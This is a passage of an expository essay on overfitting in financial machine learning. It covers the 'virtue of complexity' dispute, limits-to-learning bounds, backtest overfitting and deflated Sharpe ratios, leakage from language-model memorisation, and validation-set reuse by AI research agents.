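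With only 12 months of data, this method can't do what would make it sensible over a long history, which is to find past months when conditions resembled today's and average the returns that followed. Dividend yields and interest rates change slowly, so the month most like this one is almost always the previous one. Recent returns therefore get the largest positive weights, and the forecast becomes a momentum rule, which buys after the market has gone up. When the predictors are volatile, all the past months look less similar to the current one, so the weights shrink and the strategy takes a smaller position.

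Kelly and colleagues noticed that the strategy cut its position before recessions, and they interpreted this as something the model had learned. Nagel attributes it to the weights, because the predictors tend to be less volatile outside recessions.

To test the explanation, Nagel wrote down a momentum rule that has no fitted coefficients:

forecast = (0.05 / average variance of the 15 predictors) × (12 × last month's return + 11 × the one before + … + 1 × the return 12 months ago) / 78

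The complex model's annual information ratio was 0.255, compared with 0.388 for the simple rule. A strategy's information ratio is the average return it earns beyond its exposure to the market, divided by the standard deviation of that extra return. When Nagel controlled for the simple rule's returns, the complex model's extra return fell by about two-thirds, and its t-statistic dropped from 2.4 to 0.9.

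### Placebo tests with artificial data

The model might have learned from the data that momentum works, so a similar track record does not prove that it failed to learn. Nagel therefore ran the same procedure on two kinds of artificial data.

In the first experiment, he kept the predictors and changed the returns. He added a random shock with a standard deviation of 10% to each month's market return, then subtracted a fifth of that shock from each of the next two months' returns. Losses now tended to follow gains, so a model that learned from its data should have stopped buying after gains.

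In the second, he kept the returns and scrambled the predictors. He modelled each predictor as its own previous value plus a surprise, flipped the sign of each surprise at random, and rebuilt the series. The new predictors moved as slowly as the old ones and were volatile at the same times, but they had lost most of whatever ability the old ones had to predict returns.

| Information ratio | 12,000 features | Simple momentum rule |
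|---|---|---|
| Actual data | 0.255 | 0.388 |
| Returns with artificial reversals | −0.193 | −0.432 |
| Scrambled predictors | 0.228 | 0.388 |

On the returns with added reversals, the model kept buying after gains and lost money. The reversals amount to correlations of about −0.15 to −0.2 between months. A correlation estimated from 12 observations has a standard error of about 0.29, so no method could have reliably detected the pattern within one 12-month window.

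The model performed almost as well with scrambled predictors as with real ones, so its success depended little on the direction in which the predictors moved. Nagel accepts that scrambling preserves information about when volatile periods occurred, which might help forecast returns. The experiment can't distinguish a model that uses this information well from a momentum rule that happened to work.

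In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Malamud and Kelly (2025) reply to the critics and run their own placebo test, with a different result. Their artificial predictors were also slow-moving, but the surprises had constant volatility, and the strategy no longer performed well. Nagel answers that constant volatility removes the feature that sets the size of the strategy's positions. Both placebo results are consistent with his explanation. The conclusion from a placebo test therefore depends on which properties of the real data the artificial data keep. A placebo for this model needs to preserve the persistence and volatility of the predictors, because these determine the weights.

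Nagel also calculated how well the method could do in theory if returns depended on thousands of predictors. He assumed an SNR of 0.2, a generous value taken from the calibration by Kelly and colleagues. With 12 months and 12,000 predictors, the timing strategy would have an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.017, compared with the roughly 0.3 they found in the data. Even without noise in returns, it would reach only about 0.10, because 12 observations determine the signal in only 12 of 12,000 directions. The calculation assumes uncorrelated predictors, and theirs are correlated, but the gap is large enough to make learning an unlikely source of the profits.

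### The missing intercept

The finance researcher Jonathan Berk objected in 2023 that no investor could have earned the reported Sharpe ratios, because they are averages over 1,000 sets of random weights. Daniel Buncic found in 2025 that the benefit of complexity disappeared when he included an intercept in the regression and averaged the forecasts across the sets of weights before measuring performance.

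A large ridge penalty pushes the forecast towards zero if the model has no intercept, and towards the average return in the training window if it has one, because ridge regression normally leaves the intercept unpenalised. Guo and colleagues prove that if the features have no predictive power, the best penalty is infinite and the best forecast is that average.

They then reran the 12,000-feature model on 12-month windows with the intercept restored. The out-of-sample R² in the table is measured against the average return over the same 12 months. The last two columns give the t-statistic of the strategy's extra return, first after adjusting for the market and then after also adjusting for a strategy that forecasts with the 12-month average.

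| 1931–2020 | R² | Sharpe ratio | t, beyond the market | t, beyond the market and the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the market | n/a | 0.51 | n/a | n/a |
| 12-month average | 0 | 0.43 | 2.70 | n/a |
| 12,000 features, ridgeless | −0.01 | 0.45 | 3.18 | 1.46 |
| 12,000 features, penalty of 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 2.91 | 1.16 |
| 12,000 features, cross-validated penalty | −0.01 | 0.43 | 2.82 | 0.69 |

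Across all penalties and sub-periods, the R² was between −0.02 and 0. The complex model earned about as much as the 12-month average, and less per unit of risk than holding the market.

The 12-month average is also a much weaker baseline than the historical average used by Goyal and Welch, which draws on the whole past. An average of 12 returns adds 1/12, or 8.3%, of the noise variance to the squared error. In the volatility-scaled data that Guo and colleagues use, the mean return is 0.16 standard deviations, so a forecast of zero adds only about 0.16², or 2.6%. If returns are roughly independent from month to month, an R² between −0.02 and 0 against the 12-month average corresponds to an R² between −8% and −6% against a forecast of zero. The model does poorly at forecasting the size of returns against both standard baselines, zero and the historical average.

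Kelly and colleagues got a similar strategy without an intercept because their features don't average zero within a window, so the regression can combine them into something that acts as an intercept. When Guo and colleagues centred the features but still left out the intercept, the ridgeless model's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.40 to 0.18. With the original features, the strategy's extra return beyond the market and the 12-month average had a t-statistic of 1.88, just short of the usual 5% threshold. This is the most favourable to the complex model of the full-period results for 12-month windows in Guo and colleagues' tables. With 120-month windows and a small fixed penalty, the extra return does pass the threshold, but they point out that an investor could not have known in advance to choose that penalty.

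Guo and colleagues also report that cross-validation chose the largest available penalty in 48% of months, which reduces the model to the 12-month average. This is weak evidence that the features contain no signal, because their procedure trains on 11 months and validates on one, so a single return determines the penalty. As the penalty grows, the forecast generally moves from the ridgeless value towards the average, and cross-validation usually picks whichever end is closer to the validation return. With returns this noisy, it would choose the largest penalty about half the time whether the features contained no signal or a weak one.

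Their block-randomisation test is more informative. In each run they replaced the features in each training window with a block from a randomly chosen period and left the returns unchanged. The actual model's Sharpe ratio was at the 33rd percentile of 100 such runs, so features from the wrong period usually did slightly better. With 120-month windows and a cross-validated penalty, the complex model's return beyond the market and the average had a t-statistic of 1.90, which is close to significant, but 26% of the randomised runs had a higher one.

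The data are too limited to support the conclusion Guo and colleagues draw from this, that standard predictors lack true forecasting power. Even a perfect forecast with an R² of 0.5%, as calculated earlier, would need about 267 years of monthly data to reach an expected t-statistic of 2 against a zero forecast. These tests cover 90 years, so a signal of that size could exist without being detected. The tests do show that this model, trained on these windows, did no better than the 12-month average.

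### Different decades, longer windows

The momentum effect that the complex model exploited has faded. Nagel finds that nearly all the strategy's gains came before the 1970s. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the return beyond the market of a strategy based on the 12-month average had a t-statistic of 3.0 in 1931–1974 and 0.9 in 1975–2020. The complex model's performance weakened in a similar way.

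Coqueret and Laguerre repeated the exercise on separate 15-year periods, about the horizon of a typical investor. With the settings used by Kelly and colleagues, the strategy returned an average of about 7% a month in 2005–2019 and 0.5% in 1975–1989, compared with 4% over the full sample. (These returns depend on the size of the positions, so only the comparison is meaningful.) They also varied the bandwidth, the multiplier that Kelly and colleagues set at 2 when they built the features. Larger values gave steadier results, but the average return fell towards zero. They argue that relationships between predictors and returns change over time, and according to their formula, any such change adds to the forecast error.

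Lengthening the training window is a simple check on whether a model learns, because more data should help if it does. Nagel points out that the market-timing strategy did best with 12 months and worse with longer windows. A related method, which also uses random features, chooses portfolios from thousands of individual stocks. Its Sharpe ratio was substantially higher with 360 months than with 12. For this method, each month supplies thousands of returns, and a long window lets the model find similar stocks in many different periods. Nagel thinks it picks up real patterns.

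The dispute over complexity has continued in that setting. In *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity*, Afsharhajari and Li (2026) generated up to 432 million candidate features and trained on 180 months of data. They compared a dense model, which uses every feature a little, with a sparse model that fits the training data just as exactly but uses at most 180 features. The dense model beat the sparse one when there were fewer candidates, but with all 432 million the sparse model was slightly ahead, with a Sharpe ratio of 3.59 against 3.53. The comparison shows that a small final model can be selected from a very large set of candidates and still perform well.

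### The reply: nominal and effective complexity

Malamud and Kelly say that the criticisms have little bearing on the original theory or findings. They defend the work partly by distinguishing nominal complexity, the number of parameters, from effective complexity, which also accounts for shrinkage. A model with 12,000 parameters and 12 observations can't have more than 12 effective degrees of freedom. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, the cross-validated version had a median of about 2.5, including one for the intercept. This low effective complexity explains why such a model does not produce extreme forecasts, and why having 12,000 parameters is not absurd in itself. But it also supports the critics, since a forecast with two or three effective degrees of freedom is a simple one.

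Malamud and Kelly also respond to Buncic, who found that small models do as well as large ones once their forecasts are averaged. They point out that averaging 1,000 models with 12 random features each produces a forecast that uses 12,000 features, which they call ensemble complexity. The argument is sound, because averaging cancels much of the variance from the random features, just as it did for Gu and colleagues' neural networks. The number of features in each model is therefore a poor measure of an ensemble's complexity, and a curve that rises or falls with that number doesn't settle whether greater complexity improves forecasts.

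They argue that the regressions can omit the intercept because the average monthly return is only 0.007, close enough to zero to ignore. Guo and colleagues respond that the regressions use returns divided by recent volatility, and that these scaled returns have a mean of 0.16 with a t-statistic of 5.

They also object that Nagel designed his momentum rule after studying the complex model, so an investor in 1930 wouldn't have thought of it. This would be a strong point if Nagel were claiming that the rule was the better investment, but he uses it to explain where the returns came from, and for that purpose it doesn't matter when he thought of it. The 12-month average, which Guo and colleagues use instead, requires no hindsight and accounts for the returns about as well.

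Nagel accepts the general theory that a large model with suitable shrinkage will often beat a small one that omits relevant predictors, but he disputes that the market-timing results demonstrate this.

### Could the signal be there but too hard to learn?

A negative out-of-sample R² doesn't rule out a real signal, as Tipton's smartphone data showed. In *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025) work out how predictable the outcome must be, given how badly the model did.

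Their derivation uses the same fact as Nagel's, that the forecast is a weighted sum of past outcomes. Each past outcome contains noise, so the forecast does too:

1. For each test month, square the weights that the forecast gives to the training outcomes and add them up. The average over the test months is the limits-to-learning gap, L.
2. The noise in the forecast has a variance of L times the noise variance. The model's squared error on new data is therefore at least (1 + L) × variance of noise. Bias would only make it larger.
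3. So the noise variance is at most the model's squared error divided by (1 + L).
4. The rest of the outcome's variance must be signal. The R² of a perfect forecast is therefore at least

(out-of-sample R² + L) / (1 + L)

In the paper's example, a model has an out-of-sample R² of −5% and L is 0.25, so the bound is 0.20 / 1.25, or 16%. If the outcome were pure noise, the model would have had an R² of −25%. It did 20 points better than that, so it must have detected some signal. For Freedman's regression on random numbers, L is about 1.02 and the out-of-sample R² is −1.02, so the bound is zero, as it should be.

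Chen and colleagues applied the method to market returns and 13 other financial series. They trained on 1933–1989 and tested on 1990–2024. Their models used up to 20,000 random features of two kinds: tanh features, which level off at extreme values, and ReLU features, which keep growing. The bounds in the table are meant to hold with 95% confidence. The last column gives the best out-of-sample R² among their models.

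| Outcome | Bound, tanh | Bound, ReLU | Best R² achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market return | 9% | 19% | 2% |
| Dividend payout ratio | 67% | 41% | 42% |
| Earnings-price ratio | 26% | 38% | 15% |
| Default yield spread | 27% | 4% | 14% |
| Treasury bill rate | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Stock market variance | 17% | 0% | 0% |

Chen, Kelly and Malamud claim that market returns are at least 20% predictable. In slides on the same work, Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2026) updated the figures to 6% and 20% for the two kinds of features. If the 20% figure is right, a perfect forecaster could time the market with an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.7, more than three times the market's historical ratio. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this would be hard to square with standard theories of asset prices, and suggest that investors can't learn the pattern either.

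The logic of the bound is sound, and it corrects the common mistake of treating any poor out-of-sample R² from a very flexible model as evidence of no signal. The R² is evidence of no signal only if it is about as poor as noise would produce. Whether the 20% is right depends on several assumptions.

One assumption behind the bound is that the noise is independent of the predictors at every date, past and future. Market data violate this. Last month's return is itself a predictor, and the dividend-price ratio rises when prices fall, so the noise in one month's return affects the next month's predictors. The bound performed well when Chen and colleagues checked it on simulated outcomes, but they generated the noise separately from the real predictors, so the simulations could not show whether this violation matters.

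The noise must also have a constant variance. Suppose L is 1 and the outcome is pure noise, but the noise variance is 25% higher in the test period than in training. The model's R² will be −0.80 instead of −1, and the bound will be 10% predictability when there is none. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues first divide each series by its recent volatility and cut off extreme values. In their simulations with changing volatility, the 95% bound stayed below the true value.

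Each bound in the table is the highest across models with 100 to 20,000 features. A single bound is supposed to be too high only 5% of the time, but the highest of many will be too high more often. The bounds also differ between the two kinds of features, at 9% and 19% for the market and 17% and zero for its variance. Two valid lower bounds can differ, in which case the larger is more informative, but differences this large suggest that the result is sensitive to details of the method.

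Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that the bound identifies outcomes worth more effort. Across the 14 series, the tanh bounds have a correlation of 0.80 with the best R² their more advanced models achieved. Most of that correlation comes from the dividend payout ratio, which has by far the highest value on both measures. Without that series, the correlation calculated from their table is about 0.3.

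Even if the bound is correct, it applies to someone who already knows the true relationship. It doesn't reveal that relationship or how much data a forecaster would need to learn it. Chen and colleagues advise looking for a better model whenever the bound is high. Each new attempt would use the same 1990–2024 returns, and the best R² figures in their table were already selected by comparing models' results in that period. For the market, the best figure in the 2026 slides is 3%.

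## Trading strategies: picking the best of many backtests

Chen and colleagues found the best R² for each financial series by comparing several models on the same test years. People who design trading strategies do this on a much larger scale. They run a backtest, which simulates how a rule would have traded in the past. Then they change the rule, run the backtest again and keep the version with the best record. Some of the chosen strategies go on trading after the backtest ends, so researchers can check how those strategies performed.

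### What happens after the backtest

Quantopian was a website where anyone could write and backtest trading strategies. *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 of these strategies with their performance on at least six months of later data. A strategy's Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in its later Sharpe ratio. The more backtests a user had run on a strategy, the further its later performance fell short of the backtest.

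The 2.5% makes the backtests look slightly worse than they were, because Sharpe ratios are noisy. An annual Sharpe ratio measured over y years has a standard error of about 1/√y, or 1.4 for six months. If the true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5 across strategies, even untuned five-year backtests would explain only about 6% of the variation in six-month results. The link between the number of backtests and the shortfall is better evidence of overfitting than the 2.5%.

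Investment banks sell rule-based strategies to pension funds and other institutions, largely based on backtests. Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez narrowed about 3,000 of these strategies to the 215 that were distinct and had enough data, according to *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017). The average backtest covered 10.7 years and the average live record 4.6. LeCompte, in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, gives a median Sharpe ratio of 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 in live trading, a fall of about three-quarters. Only 18 strategies matched or beat their backtests, and 65 had a negative live ratio. Bad luck could explain many of the negative ratios, since about a quarter of strategies with a true ratio of 0.31 would have a negative one over 4.6 years by chance.

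The 2008 financial crisis explains little of the fall. When Suhonen and colleagues compared only the three years on either side of each launch, the median fall was still 62%. Complexity mattered more than the crisis. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018) reports that the most complex strategies lost over 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest. This is consistent with overfitting, because complex strategies have more settings to tune. The fall was even larger, at 90%, for strategies that banks had already withdrawn, according to *Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace*.

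Picking the best backtest probably doesn't account for the whole drop in Sharpe ratio from 1.20 to 0.31. Over 10.7 years the standard error is about 0.31, so the drop is about 2.9 standard errors. Luck would add that much if each bank had chosen its product from about 300 independent versions, which is possible but a lot for every product.

Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, studied 1,726 strategies that ten institutions marketed between 2009 and 2025, with returns rescaled to 10% annual volatility. The average return fell from 4.1% in the last year before launch to 1.0% in the first year after it. Similar strategies tend to do well at the same time, and the fall was largest among those launched after a strong run for their whole category. Returns fell by about 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points in the two-fifths of launches that followed the strongest runs, and rose by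 about 0.8 points in the fifth that followed the weakest. Launching after a good run also selects on past results, but it selects when to launch a strategy rather than which version of a rule to use.

Liu also found that a strategy with a pre-launch return 10 points higher than another's earned only about 1.4 points more after launch. The advantage shrank to about 0.3 points when measured against the average of similar strategies. Liu concludes that the backtests mostly reflect favourable market conditions, not skill. The peer comparison supports this, but the 1.4-point figure on its own doesn't. A single year's Sharpe ratio has a standard error of 1, so noise alone would reduce a 10-point advantage to about 1.4 if the true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.4.

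### The best of 45 useless strategies

A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but over five years its measured ratio varies around zero with a standard error of 1/√5, or 0.45. As with Freedman's random predictors, the best of many will look good by chance. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for N independent strategies without skill and y years of data:

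expected best Sharpe ratio ≈ (1/√y) × [0.423 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × z(1 − 1/(2.718 × N))]

Here z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For 45 strategies the two z values are 2.01 and 2.40, so the bracketed expression is 2.24. Dividing by √5 gives 1.00.

The table applies the formula to other numbers of strategies. The last column gives what Bailey and colleagues call the minimum backtest length, which here is the number of years that keeps the expected best ratio at 1.

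| Independent useless strategies | Expected best Sharpe ratio, five years | Chance that the best exceeds 1, five years | Years needed to keep the expected best at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 12% | 2.5 |
| 45 | 1.00 | 44% | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 72% | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | nearly 100% | 10.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.18 | nearly 100% | 23.7 |

Bailey and colleagues write that anyone who tries more than 45 versions of a strategy on five years of data is "almost guaranteed" to find one with a Sharpe ratio of 1, even if the true ratio of every version is zero. That overstates their result, since with 45 versions the best ratio exceeds 1 slightly less than half the time. The expected best ratio also grows slowly, rising by only 50% when the number of strategies goes from a thousand to a million.

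They also generated 1,000 daily prices, about four years' worth, from a random walk, in which past prices carry no information about future changes. They then looked for the best monthly trading rule by varying the entry day, the holding period, the size of loss that triggers an exit, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best of 8,800 combinations had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A significance test that didn't account for the search would put the probability that the true ratio was below zero at less than 1%.

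For 8,800 independent strategies, the formula predicts a best ratio of about 1.9. The best ratio found was 1.27, which is what the formula predicts for about 100. Many of the combinations were nearly the same rule, such as buying on the 11th trading day of the month and holding for four days or for five. One run gives only a rough estimate, but the search clearly covered fewer distinct strategies than the number of combinations suggests.

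### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turn the expected best ratio into a hurdle for the chosen strategy:

1. Record every strategy tried, including the failures. Call their number N and the variance of their Sharpe ratios V.
2. Multiply √V by the expression in square brackets above. This is the hurdle, the ratio that the best of N useless strategies would be expected to reach.
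3. Measure how far the chosen strategy's ratio, SR, is above the hurdle:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ((SR − hurdle) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) / 4 × SR²))

Sharpe ratios in this formula are per day, T is the number of days, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below x. The result is between 0 and 1, and equals 0.5 for a strategy that exactly meets the hurdle. Skewness measures how lopsided the returns are, and kurtosis measures how often extreme ones occur. A strategy that earns a little on most days and sometimes loses a lot has negative skewness. This makes its Sharpe ratio less reliable, and lowers the result if that ratio is above the hurdle.

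*From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) applies the formula to a rule that trades PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares, betting that unusual gaps between their prices will close. The best of 901 versions had an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.28 and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.423, so it didn't quite reach the hurdle.

Requiring a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.95 is far stricter than an ordinary test at the 5% level. With 100 independent useless strategies and ten years of data, the hurdle is an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.80, and a deflated ratio of 0.95 requires about 1.32. The best of the 100 would reach that in only about one search in 700. The test is so strict because the hurdle already allows for an average amount of luck, and the 0.95 requirement adds another 1.6 standard errors, although the best of 100 results varies by much less than one. A deflated-ratio cut-off of 0.77 would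 give a false alarm in 5% of searches.

Strict cut-offs also reject many good strategies. In the same setting, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, which is higher than the market's long-run ratio, would pass the 0.95 cut-off about 16% of the time and the 0.77 cut-off about 45% of the time.

Almost no strategy can pass when the test record is short. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) evaluated trading strategies on 139 days of test data after logging 545 trials. The hurdle was a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 a day, or about 4 a year, far above what any of its strategies achieved. A further exploratory study brought the log to 1,620 trials, which by the same formula raises the hurdle only to about 0.29 a day. The short test period matters more than the number of trials. Even a single strategy fixed in advance would need an annual Sharpe ratio of about 2.2 to pass a one-sided 5% test on 139 days.

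### Counting the tries

The accuracy of a deflated Sharpe ratio depends on a complete record of trials, which researchers rarely have. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, the variance V comes from seven versions of one exit rule, the only trials that could be rerun, although other trials had also changed the rules for buying. *VST* (2026) reports results for the top 20 of 852 candidate portfolios, but correcting for skewness and kurtosis was impossible because its system had stored only each portfolio's Sharpe ratio, not its returns.

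It is safest to have software keep the log. The system in *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) uses language models to search for strategies and records every distinct strategy it evaluates, so N and V don't depend on anyone's memory. When the history is incomplete, *QuantCortex* (2026) reports ordinary performance figures and states that they hold only for the strategies in the study. No log can include everything, though, because a researcher who starts from a published strategy benefits from other people's search.

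Strategies are also rarely independent. In *MadEvolve* (2026), language models rewrite trading systems over many rounds, and each new version builds on the results of earlier ones. Correlation can greatly reduce the effective size of a search. Suppose all 852 candidates were useless and each pair had a correlation of 0.9. Most of their luck would be shared, so it wouldn't help any one candidate stand out. The best would beat the average by only √(1 − 0.9), or 32%, of the margin expected from independent candidates. The best of just four independent strategies would have about the same margin.

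*Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) estimates an effective number of independent trials from the correlations between the settings searched. Correlated strategies have similar Sharpe ratios, which already lowers their variance, V. If a researcher replaces N with the effective number, V should therefore be the variance across independent groups of strategies. Otherwise the correlation is counted twice and the hurdle is too low.

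Correcting for the number of trials also doesn't fix errors in the simulation. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) points out that a strategy can pass every correction for multiple testing and still have materially different Sharpe ratios in different backtesting programs.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

A researcher could avoid counting trials by holding back some data and testing the chosen strategy on it. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, object that the researcher often knows what markets did in the held-back years, that a short hold-out gives weak evidence, and that a hold-out doesn't account for the number of strategies tried. The last objection holds only if the researcher tests another strategy on the hold-out after seeing the first result. López de Prado (2018), in *The 10 Reasons Most Machine Learning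 Funds Fail*, says it typically takes about 20 rounds of backtesting to find a false strategy at the 5% level, even if each backtest is out-of-sample. That is the average for independent rounds, and the chance of at least one false discovery within 20 is 64%.

Bailey and colleagues propose a way to reuse the data systematically. It asks whether choosing the best backtest helps at all:

1. Make a table with a row for each day and a column for each strategy tried, containing the strategy's profit or loss on that day.
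2. Cut the rows into 16 consecutive blocks of equal length. With four years of data, each block is a quarter.
3. Choose eight blocks as the in-sample half and use the other eight as the out-of-sample half. There are 12,870 ways to do this.
4. For each way, find the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio in-sample and see where it ranks out-of-sample among all the strategies.
5. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of the 12,870 cases in which that strategy ranks below the median.

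In one of their examples this probability was 74%, so a strategy picked at random would usually have done better than the one with the best backtest. For a real investment strategy, it was about 4%. They suggest rejecting anything above 5%.

The measure is easy to misread. It averages 50% for a set of useless strategies, but also for a set of equally good ones, where any choice would be fine. The result also depends on which other strategies are included. Adding a hundred obviously bad ones lowers the median, which makes the winner look like a reliable choice.

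The 12,870 cases all come from the same 16 blocks, so they also contain far less information than 12,870 independent cases would. Bailey and colleagues put the estimation error below one percentage point, which would be right for independent cases, but the real uncertainty is much larger, as it is with the folds in cross-validation. They also report that higher in-sample ratios usually go with lower out-of-sample ones, and take this as a sign that overfitting harms future returns. Part of that pattern arises because a strategy's total profit over the whole record is fixed, so a better result in one half means a worse one in the other.

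### Overlapping returns: purging and embargo

If a strategy relies on a fitted model, information can also leak between the training and test data during cross-validation. Suppose a model forecasts the return over the next five days at the end of each day. The forecast made on day 100 covers days 101 to 105 and the one made on day 101 covers days 102 to 106, so the two outcomes share four days and have a correlation of 0.8.

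Randomly shuffled folds greatly exaggerate performance here. Because the five-day windows overlap, a model that predicts each five-day return by averaging those recorded for the day before and the day after has an R² of 80% when both are in the training set, even if daily returns are pure noise. A flexible model can unintentionally come close to this, because slow-moving predictors such as interest rates are almost identical on neighbouring days and so allow the model to match each day with its neighbours.

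Keeping the days in order limits the leak to the edges of the test period. López de Prado's *Advances in Financial Machine Learning* (2018) describes two ways to close it. Purging removes the training observations whose outcome periods overlap with those of the test set. An embargo also removes some training observations just after the test set. In the timeline below, the test set covers days 101 to 120, and one predictor is the average return over the latest ten days.

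| Day of the observation | Days its return covers | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 96 | Up to 101 | Training |
| 97–100 | 98–105 | Purged |
| 101–120 | 102–125 | Test |
| 121–124 | 122–129 | Purged |
| 125–134 | 126–139 | Embargoed |
| 135 onwards | 136 onwards | Training |

The return for day 125 doesn't overlap with any test return, but its predictor averages days 116 to 125, which are part of the test outcomes. The ten-day embargo removes every observation with this problem. No embargo is needed before the test set, because someone forecasting on day 101 would know what had happened up to then. The rolling validation that Gu and colleagues used for stocks has no training data after the test period, so it needs only the purge before it.

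Purging protects against leakage from overlapping returns but does not correct for the number of strategies tried. A researcher who purges every fold correctly can still test a thousand versions and pick one that performed best by luck.

### Tests of the guards on simulated markets

In a simulated market, the researcher knows which strategies work and can therefore test how well validation methods guard against overfitting. *Backtest Overfitting in the Machine Learning Era* (Arian, Norouzi Mobarekeh and Seco, 2024) compared several ways of splitting the data. The best was a combinatorial version of purged cross-validation, which holds out many different combinations of blocks, producing many backtests instead of one. It had a lower probability of backtest overfitting and better deflated Sharpe ratios than ordinary cross-validation, purged cross-validation or rolling validation, which did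 notably badly. A single rolling backtest depends heavily on one sequence of events, so its result is noisy.

That ranking may not carry over fully to real markets. The combinatorial method trains some models on data from after the test period. This does little harm in a simulation whose rules stay the same, but in real markets a strategy may work only because it learned from later conditions, and no investor could have used it at the time. Rolling validation is noisier, but it trains only on past data, as an investor would have to.

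Another guard, the model confidence set, did poorly in simulations. This statistical procedure compares many models and keeps those it can't tell apart from the best. *How hard is it to pick the right model?* tested it on a simple machine-learning trading problem and found that it wasn't robust to multiple testing and needed a very high signal-to-noise ratio to be useful, which markets don't have.

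Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, proposes running a researcher's complete procedure, including the search, on synthetic data with no predictability. If the procedure still finds significant results in rolling tests, its results on real data can't be trusted. This extends the shuffled-label test that Ambroise and McLachlan used on cancer data. Unlike the deflated Sharpe ratio, it doesn't require knowing the number of independent trials in the search, because rerunning the search accounts for them automatically. The method works only for searches that a computer can repeat, and, as in the dispute over Nagel's placebo tests, the result depends on which features of real markets the synthetic data keep.

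### Language models that know the outcome

A language model can learn how past events turned out from text written after them. If a model trained on text up to 2024 reads a news story from February 2020 and forecasts the market's next month, it may use what it learned about the crash that March. Neither splitting the price data by date nor purging prevents this, because the model learned the information in training, before the backtest began.

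Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found in *The Memorization Problem* that language models could recall exact values of major economic indicators from before the end of their training data, but not from after it. Telling a model to ignore anything later than a given date did not stop it from using what it remembered. Hiding names and dates did not offer adequate protection either, because the models could often work out from small clues which company a text described.

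A model can produce an impressive backtest even if it has memorized only a small share of past outcomes. Suppose it has memorized whether the market rose or fell on one trading day in ten, and guesses on the rest. On the memorized days, it earns the size of the market's move, which averages 0.8 standard deviations. Its average daily return is then 0.08 standard deviations, which gives an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.3.

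*Profit Mirage* (2025) tested trading agents built on language models and found that their high backtested returns disappeared in the period after the models' training data ended. But the size of the bias depends on the task. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) judged it to be modest when models use news to predict the next day's stock returns. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, they trained a series of models, each only on text available up to a certain date, and these had Sharpe ratios similar to that of a much larger conventional model. A likely reason is that many documents mention the level of the stock market in a famous month, while few record how one company's shares moved on an ordinary day.

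The simplest protection is to test a model only on data from after its training. *StockBench* (2025) did this by having language models trade a small set of large US stocks over four months of 2025. Most failed to beat buying and holding the same stocks. Four months is too short to show much either way, because an annual Sharpe ratio estimated over that period has a standard error of about 1.7. A strategy with a true ratio of 1 would lose money in 28% of four-month periods.

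Such a strategy would need four years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2. Few developers would keep using the same language model for that long, and a newer one would probably have those four years in its training data, so the test would have to start again.

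## AI research agents: searching for models against one validation set

The designers of trading strategies searched through backtests themselves, but software can now run the whole search. An AI research agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files and run programs. It changes some training code, trains a model, checks that model's score on a validation set and decides what to try next. In one run, it may score models on the same validation set hundreds of times.

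### One run of an agent

Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, compared six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks, with 100 steps per run. The simplest agent, Autoresearch, works like this:

1. Start from a working program and its validation score.
2. Propose a change, such as a different model or training schedule, and edit the code.
3. Train the model and score it on the validation set.
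4. Keep the change if the score improved. Otherwise go back to the previous version.
5. Repeat until the steps run out.

The benchmark then scores the best version on a test set that the agent never saw. Autoresearch improved on the starting programs almost exactly as much as the most elaborate agent, which keeps several lines of work open at once. It improved on them clearly more than the other four agents did.

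The validation outcomes shape the final program even though no model in this loop trains on them. Every decision to keep or drop a change depends on those outcomes and affects what the agent tries next. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse.

### How a search fits data that no model trained on

Picking the best of many fixed candidates inflates its score, but the inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates, as it did with useless backtests. On a validation set of 4,000 cases with coin-flip labels, the best of 100 unrelated useless models will typically score about 52%.

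An agent that builds on its own successes can overfit the validation set more. Suppose each change it makes is useless and flips the predictions for 64 randomly chosen cases out of 4,000. The agent keeps the changes that raise the score by luck and builds on them, so the lucky gains add up. By a rough calculation, after 100 steps the validation score will be between 54% and 55%, while the true accuracy is still 50%.

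A deliberate attack raises the validation score further. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a contestant who submits many sets of random guesses, keeps the sets that score above 50% and submits their majority vote. With 1,000 sets and 4,000 cases, the best single set would typically score 52.6%. The roughly 500 sets kept would average only 50.6%, but their majority vote would score about 61%. The inflation grows with the square root of the ratio of submissions to cases.

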